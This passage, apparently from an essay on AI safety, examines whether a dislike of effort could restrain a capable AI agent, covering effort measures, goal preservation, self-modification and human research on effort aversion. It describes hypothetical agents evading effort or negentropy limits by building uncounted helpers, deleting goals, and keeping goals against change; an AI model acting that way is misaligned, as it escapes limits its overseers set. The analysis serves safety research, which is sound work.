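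The smile example works because the horrible plan happens to take a lot of work. Broadcasting a false emergency alert takes hardly any energy, so a limit on energy use would do little to prevent it.

The number of joules also depends on which energy use is counted. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the energy used by a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. Counting mainly the active AI chips gives 0.10 watt-hours per prompt. Adding the supporting processors, idle machines and overheads such as cooling raises the figure to 0.24 watt-hours. Both figures leave out the energy used to train the model. An agent whose energy limit was measured this way could train a helper without using up any of it.

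A limit in joules also loosens over time. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy for a typical prompt fell 33-fold in a year, so the same allowance would have covered 33 times as many prompts by the end. More efficient chips would not loosen a limit on computing steps, but better algorithms would still get more out of each step.

Measuring effort in hours is even easier to get around. Suppose a job takes ten hours on one computer or one hour on a hundred. An agent that counts only hours will choose the hundred computers, which together do ten times as much computing. A reader of Kinniment's essay suggested counting negentropy, roughly the usable order that all physical work consumes, because this would put a real bound on the system. But Armstrong's follow-up lists a negentropy limit among the restrictions that a subagent tends to evade, so even with a better unit, we still have to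 decide whose use counts.

AI companies already measure effort in tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model processes. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a cap on the total work its Claude models do over a long job, and a separate setting for how thoroughly they reason about each step. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort setting in its programming tool also affects how many files the model reads and how much it checks. At low effort, the model is more likely to ask the user for information than to look for it, which saves tokens even if the user needs an hour to find it.

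Kinniment expects any measure of thinking to have loopholes, but suggests that even a crude measure might partly prevent the agent from finding them. If searching for plans is penalized, the agent will settle for the first one that is good enough, and may never find a loophole. Suppose the values of possible plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each plan the agent looks at subtracts 0.02 from its score. If the best plan so far is worth m, looking at another adds (1 − m)²/2 on average, before the penalty. This equals 0.02 when m is 0.8, so the agent takes the first plan worth at least 0.8.

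One plan in five meets the agent's threshold. If one in a thousand exploits a loophole and scores very highly, the agent will pick a loophole plan about 0.5% of the time. If the search penalty were a hundredth as large, the agent would hold out for a score of 0.98, and the figure would be 5%. A larger penalty therefore makes the agent less likely to evade it. But even with the larger penalty, the agent has about a 39% chance of picking at least one loophole plan in a hundred choices. Kinniment warns that an agent that fully escapes the penalty goes straight back to maximising.

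### Disliking work and disliking strain

A capable agent might also be able to change how work affects it. Suppose the agent with the task can spend 1 unit of effort on a pill that removes its dislike of work. After taking the pill, it would become a perfectionist and spend 500 units of effort to raise the benefit of the task from 100 to 120. Like Gandhi with his pill, the agent judges this change by its current goals.

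If the agent dislikes effort itself, taking the pill is worth 120 − 1 − 500 = −381. Doing the task in the ordinary way is worth 50, so the agent refuses the pill. Now suppose it dislikes only the strain that normally comes with effort, one unit of strain for each unit of work, and the pill removes that strain. The 500 units no longer count against taking the pill, which is now worth 120 − 1 = 119. The agent takes it and does ten times as much work as it would have without it.

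The second agent is still pursuing its goal, since it prefers to avoid strain and has found an excellent way to do so. If Anyone Builds It predicts that a lazy AI would be willing to cure its laziness. That prediction is right for an agent like this one but wrong for an agent that dislikes the work itself.

The result also depends on what the pill removes. If it only stopped the agent from minding the strain, an agent that wanted to avoid strain would still foresee 500 units of it and refuse the pill. Similarly, someone who dreads pain may welcome an anaesthetic but refuse a drug that would leave them in pain but indifferent to it.

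In people, effort and the feeling of strain are different. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* defines effort as the energy used to perform an action, and treats the experience of using it as separate. A review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), concluded that demanding mental tasks use only 5% more brain energy than rest. Someone who disliked using energy and nothing else would therefore have only a slight reason to prefer television to an exam.

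Strain doesn't track difficulty closely either. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) note in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that a blurred image can be hard to make out without feeling effortful, and that the setting affects how people rate a task's effort.

A machine could face the same choice without feeling anything. If training made it dislike high readings on its power meter, disconnecting the meter would have the same effect as the pill, but disconnecting it wouldn't help if the machine disliked using power.

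### Getting more done with less effort

Even if the agent counts the right effort and never loses its dislike of it, greater ability can still weaken the restraint. In another invented example, an output of x brings the agent a benefit of 100x/(x + 10), which rises quickly at first and then slowly approaches 100. Each unit of effort produces A units of output, where A measures the agent's ability, and subtracts 1 from the benefit.

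If the agent spends effort e, its output is Ae, and it wants to make 100Ae/(Ae + 10) − e as large as possible. At that point, a little more effort adds benefit at the rate of 1000A/(Ae + 10)² per unit. The agent keeps working until this rate has fallen to 1, which happens when (Ae + 10)² = 1000A. The best amount of effort is therefore e = (√(1000A) − 10)/A. (If A is 0.1 or less, even the first bit of effort isn't worthwhile, and the agent does nothing.)

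| Ability (A) | Effort | Output | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 22 | 68.4 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 306 | 96.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3,152 | 99.7 |

The agent has the same utility function in every row. Someone watching only how hard it works would think it was getting lazier, yet its output grows almost 150-fold. The last tenfold rise in output adds less than 3 to its benefit, but if every unit of output also uses land or annoys the neighbours, that harm grows tenfold too. The dislike of effort still has some effect, because without it the agent would have no reason to stop.

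In Su's model, ability weakens the restraint faster, because the benefit of extra work doesn't diminish. An agent that becomes ten times as productive gets ten times the benefit from each unit of effort, so it works ten times as hard, up to full effort. If it doesn't hit that limit, its output grows a hundredfold.

Human working hours look more like the example in the table. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, report that hours worked in developed countries fell by a little under half a percent a year, which roughly halves them over 150 years. Output kept growing. They show that this pattern could arise even if people's preferences for consumption and leisure didn't change. Higher pay makes an extra hour of work more rewarding, but it also lets people afford more rest, and hours fall even if the second effect is only slightly stronger. If productivity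 grew by 2% a year, it would rise almost twentyfold in 150 years, so people working half as long would still produce nearly ten times as much.

These figures show that a society can keep working less while producing more. They don't establish that people dislike work for its own sake, since people may want the time for other things.

How effort is measured can make the problem worse. *An Integrated Perspective* distinguishes absolute effort from relative effort, which is the energy used as a share of the most someone could use. An agent that disliked only relative effort would dislike a given job half as much after doubling its hardware.

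Output would stay at 22 as ability grows only if the agent's dislike of effort grew just as fast. At A = 100, each unit of effort would have to subtract 100, which is the same as subtracting 1 for each unit of output. The agent would then in effect dislike producing things, however little work they took, which is closer to a penalty for side effects than to laziness.

A limited goal would also hold output down. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible in limited space and time, with limited effort. If the benefit in the example stopped rising at an output of 20, the agent would produce 20 at all three levels of ability. Arbital uses the enchanted broomstick in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" to show how a limited goal can go wrong. The broomstick keeps pouring water into a full cauldron because, like the agent with the pink car, it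 is never certain enough to stop.

As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, even a slight dislike of effort would stop the broomstick, as long as it also disliked effort by its helpers. A more capable broomstick would then make only a few more checks.

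## Whether an agent that can change its goals has reason to keep them

A dislike of effort restrains the broomstick only while the dislike lasts. An agent that can rewrite itself could remove the dislike. The second of the four views is based on the assumption that it would not want to, because of goal-content integrity, an agent's instrumental reason to protect its present final goals.

Bostrom thinks an agent's reason to keep its goals is in a sense even more basic than its reason to survive. A program that can copy itself or move to another computer may care little about any particular machine, as long as something with its goals carries on. Omohundro had already argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Both allow exceptions, some of which matter more for a lazy agent than for one that wants paperclips.

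### When changing a goal serves the goal

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says that exceptions to agents' keeping their goals arise because an agent's utility function is physically stored in the world the agent cares about. The oddest case is an agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero. It does best by overwriting the function with a constant zero. Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such a system.

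Bostrom gives a more familiar version, in which an agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. A lazy agent can have a goal of this kind, since someone may dislike work and also wish to enjoy it. Suppose an agent counts the extra work it would do if it stopped being lazy as a loss of 30, but values becoming industrious at 40. By its present goals, it gains 10 from changing, so it changes. If it valued becoming industrious at only 20, it would stay lazy. The argument that a lazy agent keeps its laziness therefore assumes that the agent has no strong wish to be different.

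Other agents can also give an agent reason to change its goals, because they may have preferences about those goals or use them to predict what it will do. In Bostrom's remaining exception, an agent can have reason to change its goals even without other agents, because its utility function takes resources to store or apply.

### What a lazy agent might throw away

Bostrom writes that an agent may delete part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources relative to the chance that it will ever make a difference. Omohundro mentions the same possibility but thinks it "probably not so likely". A lazy agent has an extra motive to delete goals, though, because consulting a goal is work, and it dislikes work even when it has computing power to spare.

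An agent can sometimes delete part of its goal without changing its behavior. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has settled the conjecture, it can save memory by deleting the half of the goal that no longer applies, and go on behaving as before.

In other cases the agent gives up something it values. For example, an agent's goals might include protecting a rare orchid. If the orchid is at stake in one decision in 10,000, and protecting it then is worth 50, considering orchids is worth an average of 0.005 per decision. If the effort of checking each decision for its effect on orchids subtracts 0.01, the agent does better by its present goals if it forgets about orchids.

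The agent has much less reason to drop the effort term itself, because the options in nearly every choice differ in how much work they take. If applying the term takes 0.2 units of effort per decision and saves 3 units in half of all decisions, it saves an average of 1.5 units per decision, far more than it uses.

The agent is more likely to drop the part of its goals that counts helpers' work. In the earlier example, an agent that counts the helper's 500 units does the task itself, which is worth 50 to it. An agent that has stopped counting them builds the helper, which is worth −405 by its original goals. Counting helpers' work is therefore worth 455 whenever such a choice comes up. But if it comes up only once in 1,000 decisions, the average gain is 0.455 per decision, and forecasting everything each option might set in motion could easily take more effort than that. The agent might then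 keep disliking its own effort but ignore everyone else's, which would free it to build the hard-working servant. Designers could make this less likely by having the agent forecast only when it is about to build or start something.

A lazy agent might also discard goals that it never acts on. Suppose painting cars pink currently takes more effort than it is worth, and keeping the goal in memory takes 1 unit of effort a year. The agent sees a 2% chance that cheap robots will let it gain 500 units from painting over the next twenty years. The expected gain is 10 units and storing the goal takes 20, so the agent deletes it. (At a 10% chance, the expected gain would be 50 units and it would keep the goal.) If the robots then arrive, the agent stays idle because it no longer wants to paint cars, even though it was idle at first only because painting took too much effort.

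### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge goal-content integrity more directly. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal-content integrity appeals only to means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

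An agent might dislike effort on Monday and delete the dislike that evening, knowing that it will then work hard all Tuesday. It rests on Monday, as its goal requires, and when it works on Tuesday it no longer has a goal that the work frustrates. On this view, it never fails to do what its goals at the time demand.

Critics reply that the agent makes the mistake on Monday evening. It still dislikes effort then, including Tuesday's effort, and keeping that dislike is a means to a restful Tuesday. Similarly, someone who wants to fly on Tuesday but burns their passport on Monday night is irrational that night, even though the plane has not left yet.

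Defenders of the timing problem accept that destroying the means to one's own goal is normally irrational, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. The traveller without a passport still wants to fly and can't, whereas the agent on Tuesday, having deleted its goal, has lost nothing that it still wants. Critics answer that means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goal, even if it will no longer have that goal when the failure comes. If so, the agent already breaks this rule when it deletes the goal.

 

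The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a related rule, under which a person should not intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it while failing to intend that means. According to its *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, someone who is breaking this rule can comply by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. Giving up the belief seems less rational than the alternatives. Dropping a goal would therefore satisfy the rule, but that is no reason to expect an agent that has the goal to drop it.

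Defenders of the timing problem concede that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually rational. They deny only that dropping it is irrational. Their concession is the more useful point for predicting what an agent will do. An agent that always picks the action with the best expected results by its present goals will ordinarily keep those goals, whether or not dropping them would be irrational. Everitt and colleagues prove this only for realistic agents that choose perfectly and know their environment perfectly, and Tětek and colleagues think such perfection is probably unattainable in any complex environment.

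The timing problem is more serious if the agent dislikes only its present effort. Suppose it does 4 units of work a day with the dislike and would do 20 without it. If it wants to keep its effort low over the next ten days, it compares 40 units with 200 and keeps the dislike. If it minds only today's work, it has no reason this evening to object to becoming industrious tomorrow, and might agree to the change for a trivial reward. With no reward either way, it would do whatever took the least effort that day. It would then stay lazy if changing itself took work, but not if routine retraining would gradually remove its laziness unless it worked to prevent that.

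### Whether keeping a goal is worth the trouble

Even an agent that would be better off keeping its goals may not bother to protect them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but not enough to justify the time needed to become one.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if survival serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve the agent's goals taken together. That depends on what the goals are and how much weight each has. A lazy agent is a clear example, since one of its goals counts against the work of protecting the others. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible among the rare cases in which the usual drives may not appear.

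A common answer is that protecting its goals would cost a superintelligence little. Gallow objects that a cost is simply something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. A more capable agent may need fewer computing steps for a safeguard, but if it hates every step, it may still skip the safeguard.

Gallow asks what can be predicted about an agent, called Sia, whose desires are unknown. Gallow treats those desires as a random draw from all possible ones and works out which choices they are likely to favour. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each, so the most one can hope to find is a bias. Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping more choices open for later, and preserving its current desires, but none towards survival, self-improvement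 or gathering resources.

A bias in this sense means only better than even odds, and Gallow gives an example in which an agent, Sia, satisfies her present desire better by letting it change. Sia must repeatedly push one of two buttons, and wants to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes her want to push the right one instead, and pushing the right one makes her want to push the left. She can keep her present desire only by pushing the right button every time, so in ten turns she would never push the left. If she lets her desires change, she alternates and pushes the left button five times.

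This gives the second view a little support. If we know nothing else about an agent, it is more likely than not to favour keeping its desires. But if we know that an agent dislikes effort, whether it protects that dislike depends on how much work the protection would take and how much work it would prevent.

### Promises, threats and rivals

Other agents can make it worthwhile for an agent to change a goal it could easily keep. Miller and colleagues think this will mostly happen when the agent cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its goals.

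In one example, an agent plays a game with Alice, who can play nice or mean. The agent would like to promise her a reward for playing nice. But once she has played nice, the agent gains nothing by paying her. Alice knows this, so she plays mean. If the agent could visibly change its goals so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would believe the promise and both would be better off.

A lazy agent can have reason to change its goals when a job is paid in advance. Suppose a client would pay 60 for a job that takes 40 units of effort. Once paid, the agent would rather skip the job, so the client never makes the offer. If the agent adds a loss of 50 for breaking a promise to its goals, and the client can see this, it will do the job and end up with 60 − 40 = 20 by its original goals. It could also win the client's trust by deleting its dislike of effort. But if it then took on another 100 units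 of work that its original goals value at nothing, the result by those goals would be −80. It therefore has reason to add the loss for breaking promises without deleting its dislike of effort.

An agent can sometimes earn trust through a good reputation instead of by rewriting itself. But Miller and colleagues point out that an agent able to rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it can always regain trust with another rewrite. Others will therefore put less faith in its reputation from the start.

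An agent may also change its goals to deter attackers. Omohundro's third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and reveals it. Retaliation takes work, so rivals may expect a lazy agent not to retaliate, and it may need the added desire more than an industrious agent would.

How much of its laziness an agent would give up depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues consider an agent far more powerful than any other, an agent that faces a few powerful others, and an agent among many equals where falling slightly behind means destruction.

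A dominant agent has nobody it needs to reassure, so it has no reason to change its goals for that purpose. A final dislike of effort would be safest from change in such an agent, which is also the kind people would have the least power to restrain by other means.

An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes to its goals, and which ones may depend on how intelligent it is. The promise to the client is one such change. Laziness could even help the agent, since neighbours who fear expansion have less to fear from an agent that visibly dislikes work. An industrious agent might adopt some laziness for that reason.

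When many agents compete, Miller and colleagues expect an agent to abandon almost all of its original utility function in favour of whatever helps it survive. If a lazy agent gave up a tenth of its remaining dislike of effort in each round of competition, only 12% would be left after twenty rounds. It would still avoid waste, because waste could destroy an agent on the edge of survival, but its economising would then be a by-product of costs rather than a final goal. An agent that wanted rest above everything else might refuse to compete and be destroyed, which would also leave fewer lazy agents.

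A change of goals that an agent makes while it is weak can also last after it becomes strong. Miller and colleagues' paper opens with a story in which a paperclip-making AI is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off, so it rewrites itself to care about their wishes as much as about paperclips. When it later becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. A lazy AI that made itself industrious to please its first employers would likewise stay industrious after it stopped needing them.

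### Agents that choose imperfectly

The agent had good reason to make each change described so far, but an agent may also lose a goal by mistake. Tětek and colleagues studied four imperfect agents: the careless chooser, the agent with a slightly wrong utility function, one with slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and one that discounts the future at the wrong rate.

With an error of 0.01, and each step worth 90% of the one before, an agent with wrong beliefs can lose at most about 1.65 of a possible 10. That is eight times the worst-case loss from a wrong utility function, but it does not grow over time, and neither does the loss from wrong discounting. An agent with any of these faults still chooses what it judges best, so it refuses rewrites that look harmful to it, and the ability to rewrite itself doesn't make its worst case any worse. If it also chooses carelessly, the loss can again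 grow exponentially.

How fast a careless chooser can deteriorate depends on how patient it is. At an error of 0.01, the formula that Tětek and colleagues derive gives these worst cases:

| Value of each step compared with the one before | Most the whole future can be worth | Step by which everything may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | 67 |
| 99% | 100 | 918 |

An impatient agent gives little weight to harm in the distant future, so laziness that consists in preferring rest now to more rest later would be especially vulnerable to change.

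But laziness might also offer some protection against self-modification. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent's utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification as such. That assumption fails for an agent that dislikes effort, because rewriting itself takes effort. If each rewrite subtracts 0.02 from the agent's utility, and the agent never accepts an option more than 0.01 worse than the best one, it will reject any rewrite that brings no benefit, even one that looks harmless. The protection disappears once a rewrite subtracts less than 0.01, and it never applies to changes that other people make.

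Limited computing power might also rule out some goals. Arbital reports second-hand Christiano's suggestion that only certain goals can stay stable in a powerful but limited agent. The suggestion came up again in the discussion under the entry, where Yudkowsky proposed to count the orthogonality thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, even if it required only 50% efficiency.

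Yudkowsky described two ways Christiano might expect the thesis to fail, and Christiano agreed that they were roughly what he had in mind. The first is that superintelligences might be able to pursue only something like internal reinforcement, not anything in the outside world. The second is that stability under reflection might be unachievable in the limit, so that no efficient agent with a single unified goal could grow large or improve itself. Neither possibility is specific to laziness. In the second case, neither a lazy agent nor an industrious one could count on staying that way.

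### Laziness that the agent never examines

Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to clarify its goals, but to remove its own irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Such reflection takes work, so a lazy agent may put off both indefinitely.

Suppose a lazy agent sees a 1% chance that its laziness is only an old habit and that dropping it would bring a gain worth 200 units of effort. The expected gain from finding out is then 2 units. The agent won't examine its laziness if doing so takes 5 units of effort, but it will if greater ability reduces the effort to 1 unit. Some laziness may therefore last only until self-examination becomes easy.

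An agent that is certain its dislike of effort is a final goal has little reason to examine that dislike. Thinking is worthwhile only when it might change a decision, and this agent expects to reject any proposal to remove the dislike. Agents that suspect their laziness is a habit are the most likely to examine it and the most likely to give it up.

A lazy agent could avoid the work of reflecting on its goals and still learn the results. Omohundro imagines designers who give an AI a kind of nausea at the thought of changing its own code. He expects the AI to get around this by building another agent to run the changed program, or by adding a layer on top of its code and changing only that. A lazy agent could similarly ask an adviser to examine its goals. If it counts only its own effort, reading the adviser's conclusion adds almost nothing to the total.

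Whether an agent's unexamined dislike of effort counts as having survived reflection depends on why the agent never examined it. Reflective stability concerns what an agent would do if it had the choice, so Gandhi's pacifism can be stable even if he never deliberates about the pill. If a lazy agent skips the examination because it correctly foresees that it would keep its dislike of effort, the dislike is stable in the same way. If it skips the examination only to avoid the effort, the dislike has lasted but is untested, and it could disappear the first time a user asks the agent to explain its idleness. To find out which kind of laziness an agent has, somebody would have to do the reflecting for it, give it the results and an effortless way to change, and see what it does.

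## What human effort aversion shows

People are the only known intelligent agents that avoid effort and can also ask themselves whether they want to be that way. Experiments on mental work help show whether their dislike of effort is basic or comes from something else they dislike, and whether training can reverse it. Nobody can offer people an effortless cure for laziness to test whether they would take it, but what they say about their own laziness gives some idea.

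### Choosing the easier deck

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work". If an animal can get the same reward in two ways, it will gradually learn to choose the one that takes less work. Psychologists and economists often assumed that the law also covered thinking, but when Kool, McGuire and colleagues wrote *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), they could find no experiment that had tested this directly.

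In their first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a coloured number. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour, and so the task, stayed the same as on the previous card 90% of the time. In the other it stayed the same only 10% of the time, so people who used that deck had to keep switching tasks. On average people chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more than half the time.

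Kool and colleagues told participants that the session would last an hour however fast they worked, so they had no reason to expect that choosing the easier deck would let them leave sooner. A wish to avoid mistakes doesn't seem to explain the choice either. Fourteen people made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck, yet they chose it 80% of the time. In a second experiment, which used letters instead of numbers, people returned to the option they had just used about as often after a round with mistakes (72%) as after a faultless one (73%).

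Twelve people in the first experiment said they had not noticed any difference between the decks, even after reading a description of it, but they still chose the easier deck 71% of the time. People therefore sometimes seem to avoid effort without knowing it, in which case they can't approve or disapprove of the habit.

In Kool and colleagues' first two experiments, a few people seemed to prefer the harder option, though they may only have liked its colour or position. In three further experiments, the researchers kept changing the options' appearance and position, and nobody showed a strong preference for the harder one. In one of these, people did subtraction, and 73% of their choices were for problems that didn't require carrying a digit.

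Harder problems also take longer, so people may have just wanted to finish each one quickly. To test this, Kool and colleagues designed a game on an 88-square board, which players could win by either filling or clearing the board. In most games the number of filled squares suddenly changed partway through. A player who had been filling the board might find it almost empty, so that clearing it would now be quicker. But switching strategy took mental work, because it reversed the rule for which key to press. Unpaid players used the slower strategy 43% of the time after such a change, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no strategy to switch from. For players who earned 1 or 10 cents a game, the figures were 32% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

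The dislike of switching can't have been very strong, since a cent was apparently enough to outweigh it. The dislike of effort can be much stronger when the work is harder. *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* reports that as a memory task became more demanding, people grew more willing to accept a painful stimulus to avoid it. By contrast, *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* describes experiments that took account of each person's skill and found people largely indifferent between two fairly similar levels of difficulty.

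Kool and colleagues conclude that mental effort has an intrinsic cost, meaning one that comes from the work itself and not just from errors or lost time. This is weaker than the claim that people want to avoid effort for its own sake. Even in a session of fixed length, the easier deck leaves more attention free for daydreaming, so opportunity costs could produce the same choices.

*The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle* argues that people are not inherently lazy, since they generally keep working as long as the outcome justifies it. But most agents with a final dislike of effort would do the same, so willingness to work for a reward can't show which kind of laziness a person has. The card experiments avoid this problem by offering no extra reward for harder work. As *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* points out, this also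 means they reveal little about people who have a goal that effort would help them reach.

### Do cleverer people avoid effort less?

If greater ability reduced laziness, more able people should avoid effort less. One experiment by Kool and colleagues fits this idea. They measured how much switching between tasks slowed down each of 19 people, then gave them the chance to avoid switching. The more switching slowed people down, the more they tended to avoid it, with a correlation of 0.54.

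That result concerns skill at one task. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar experiment with about 800 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time on average. People with higher IQs chose it slightly more often, possibly because they found out sooner which option was easier. The correlation was 0.21, so differences in IQ accounted for only about 4% of the variation in choices.

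These findings are compatible, because someone who is good at a task has less strain to avoid, and someone who is good at reasoning in general may be better at avoiding it. Neither result supports confident conclusions about a mind far more capable than a person's, but the larger study provides no evidence that intelligence alone makes people industrious.

### Does thinking feel bad?

People's choices show what they avoid, but not how it feels. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies that had measured feelings directly. The studies covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including fighter pilots in a simulator and surgeons operating on patients. All of them had filled in a NASA questionnaire that asks how hard they had to work and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

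Tasks that people rated 10 points higher for effort, on a 100-point scale, also scored about 8.5 points higher for these unpleasant feelings. The link held for repetitive and varied tasks, for people with and without a university education, and whether or not people could decide how to do the work. David and colleagues suggest that mental effort is inherently aversive. Still, the average score for unpleasant feelings was only 35 out of 100.

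The comparison is between group averages, so it doesn't show that a particular person feels worse whenever they try harder. No one varied the effort to see how feelings changed, so people who felt frustrated may have inferred that their task was hard work. Most participants also received the same pay however demanding their task was, so David and colleagues can't rule out that people on the harder tasks felt underpaid.

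In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) raise two further objections. They argue that the question about effort measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. Someone absorbed in a detective novel may be thinking hard without finding it difficult. They also doubt that the studies included thinking that people had started of their own accord. Theories of motivation predict that this kind of thinking feels better the more intense it is.

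David and colleagues anticipated something like the second objection, and replied that effort felt no less unpleasant in tasks that gave people more control. But being free to choose a route in a driving simulator is different from choosing to drive. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* separates the effort a task demands from the effort a person decides to give it. Demanded effort was associated with negative feelings, and freely given effort with positive ones. This supports Grund and colleagues, and suggests that part of what people dislike about work is having to do it.

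Another study casts doubt on whether people avoid effort itself. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both while doing a memory task. As the task went on, their effort ratings tended to fall, while their discomfort ratings rose. Discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether they would be willing to do the task again. If this is typical, people mostly dislike the discomfort that comes with effort and would not object to hard work that stopped being unpleasant. They would then be poor evidence that an intelligent agent can have a final dislike of effort itself.

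### A possible cost in the brain

Strain might have a physical cause. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) propose that glutamate, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other, builds up during hours of concentration. Too much of it outside the cells can be toxic. They suggest that concentrating becomes harder after a day of demanding mental work because the brain has to keep glutamate within safe limits.

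Forty people worked on letter tasks for 6.25 hours, 24 on a hard version and 16 on an easy one. In one task, the easy group compared each letter with the one before it, while the hard group compared it with the letter three places earlier. Between rounds, participants chose between €50 and a smaller sum that required less waiting or less effort.

Over the day, the hard group increasingly chose the smaller, easier rewards, while the easy group did not. The hard group became no more cautious about lotteries, where the €50 came with a risk of getting nothing. Both groups reported growing tired at about the same rate and kept doing their letter tasks well. So people can become less willing to make an effort without feeling more tired than others or performing worse as the day goes on.

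Brain scans at the end of the day detected more glutamate in the hard group than in the easy group, in a region at the front of the brain that helps to control attention. The gap opened because glutamate fell in the easy group, whereas Wiehler and colleagues had expected it to rise in the hard group. They suggest that everyone started with a high level, perhaps because the scanner was unfamiliar, and that only the easy group had a chance to clear it. A measure of how freely glutamate and a related chemical moved did rise in the hard group. Both chemicals usually move faster outside cells. People in whom this measure rose more also shifted more towards the easier rewards, with a correlation of 0.43.

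Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, calculates that a build-up of glutamate outside the cells can't explain the scans. Glutamate levels differed by about 10% between the groups. If that much glutamate had collected outside the cells, its concentration there would have been about a hundred times the level that kills brain cells within minutes. Even if every connection between cells released its store of glutamate at once, the amount a scanner can detect would rise by only about 0.15%. Möller also points out that nobody scanned the participants before they started. The easy task may have become routine, so that the brain needed less energy for it.

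This is a strong objection to the explanation, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that people's choices changed. Möller also considers it plausible that hard thinking uses up some resource. The later paper *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* reports that people with more of two other chemicals, lactate and aspartate, in one frontal region were more averse to mental effort.

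Even if researchers confirmed that effort has a physical cost, avoiding that cost might not be people's goal. A tired person can want rest without wanting to save energy. Removing the cost and seeing whether the aversion went away would help test this, but nobody knows how to do that.

### Learning to value effort

Millions of people choose to play chess, even though it is hard work. People avoid effort, but they also seek it out and value what they achieve with it, a puzzle that Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola named in *The Effort Paradox* (2018).

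The harder task may not be harder for the people who choose it, or they may not mind the extra effort. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* considers both explanations. Most participants in its experiments strongly preferred the easier task, but some occasionally chose the harder one, especially for a larger reward.

David and colleagues propose instead that people enjoy chess despite the effort, because winning and improving matter more to them than the strain. Kool and colleagues similarly compare someone doing a crossword to a weightlifter, who puts up with heavy work for other benefits. In both accounts, effort is still a drawback, and people choose the activity because the benefits outweigh it.

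The weightlifter example also raises a difficulty, because a machine that lifted the weights would defeat the purpose. People value some achievements partly because they were hard. The psychologist Erik Bijleveld, who worked on the review of 170 studies, says on a Radboud University page that generative AI can save people a lot of annoying brainwork, but expects the results to be less rewarding when they have taken less effort.

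People may also persuade themselves to value effort after they have made it. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that past effort made a reward seem more valuable when people had worked for themselves, but still made it seem less valuable when they had worked for somebody else. If effort were simply good in itself, who gets the money should not matter so much.

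The psychologist Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness describes how a liking for effort could arise. When rewards regularly follow hard work, the feeling of effort becomes a secondary reinforcer, something that acquires value because it has come before rewards. *Training Willpower* describes the result as a higher expectation of reward from any task that feels effortful.

David and colleagues describe a typical experiment, published in 1979, in which Eisenberger and colleagues rewarded five hungry rats for running back and forth along an alley five times, and another five for doing so once. The rats that had run further for their food then worked harder at a new task, pressing a lever. Ten rats is a very small sample, but many later experiments with animals and people had similar results.

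Clay and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Cognitive Effort Increases the Intrinsic Value of Mental Labor*, adapted the method for people. As *The pleasure of effort* explains, they rewarded effort without also rewarding success by basing the reward on physical signs of effort in the heart and circulation, which they measured while people did memory tasks of varying difficulty. People trained this way later chose harder arithmetic problems than people whose rewards had not depended on effort, even though they knew there would be no more rewards.

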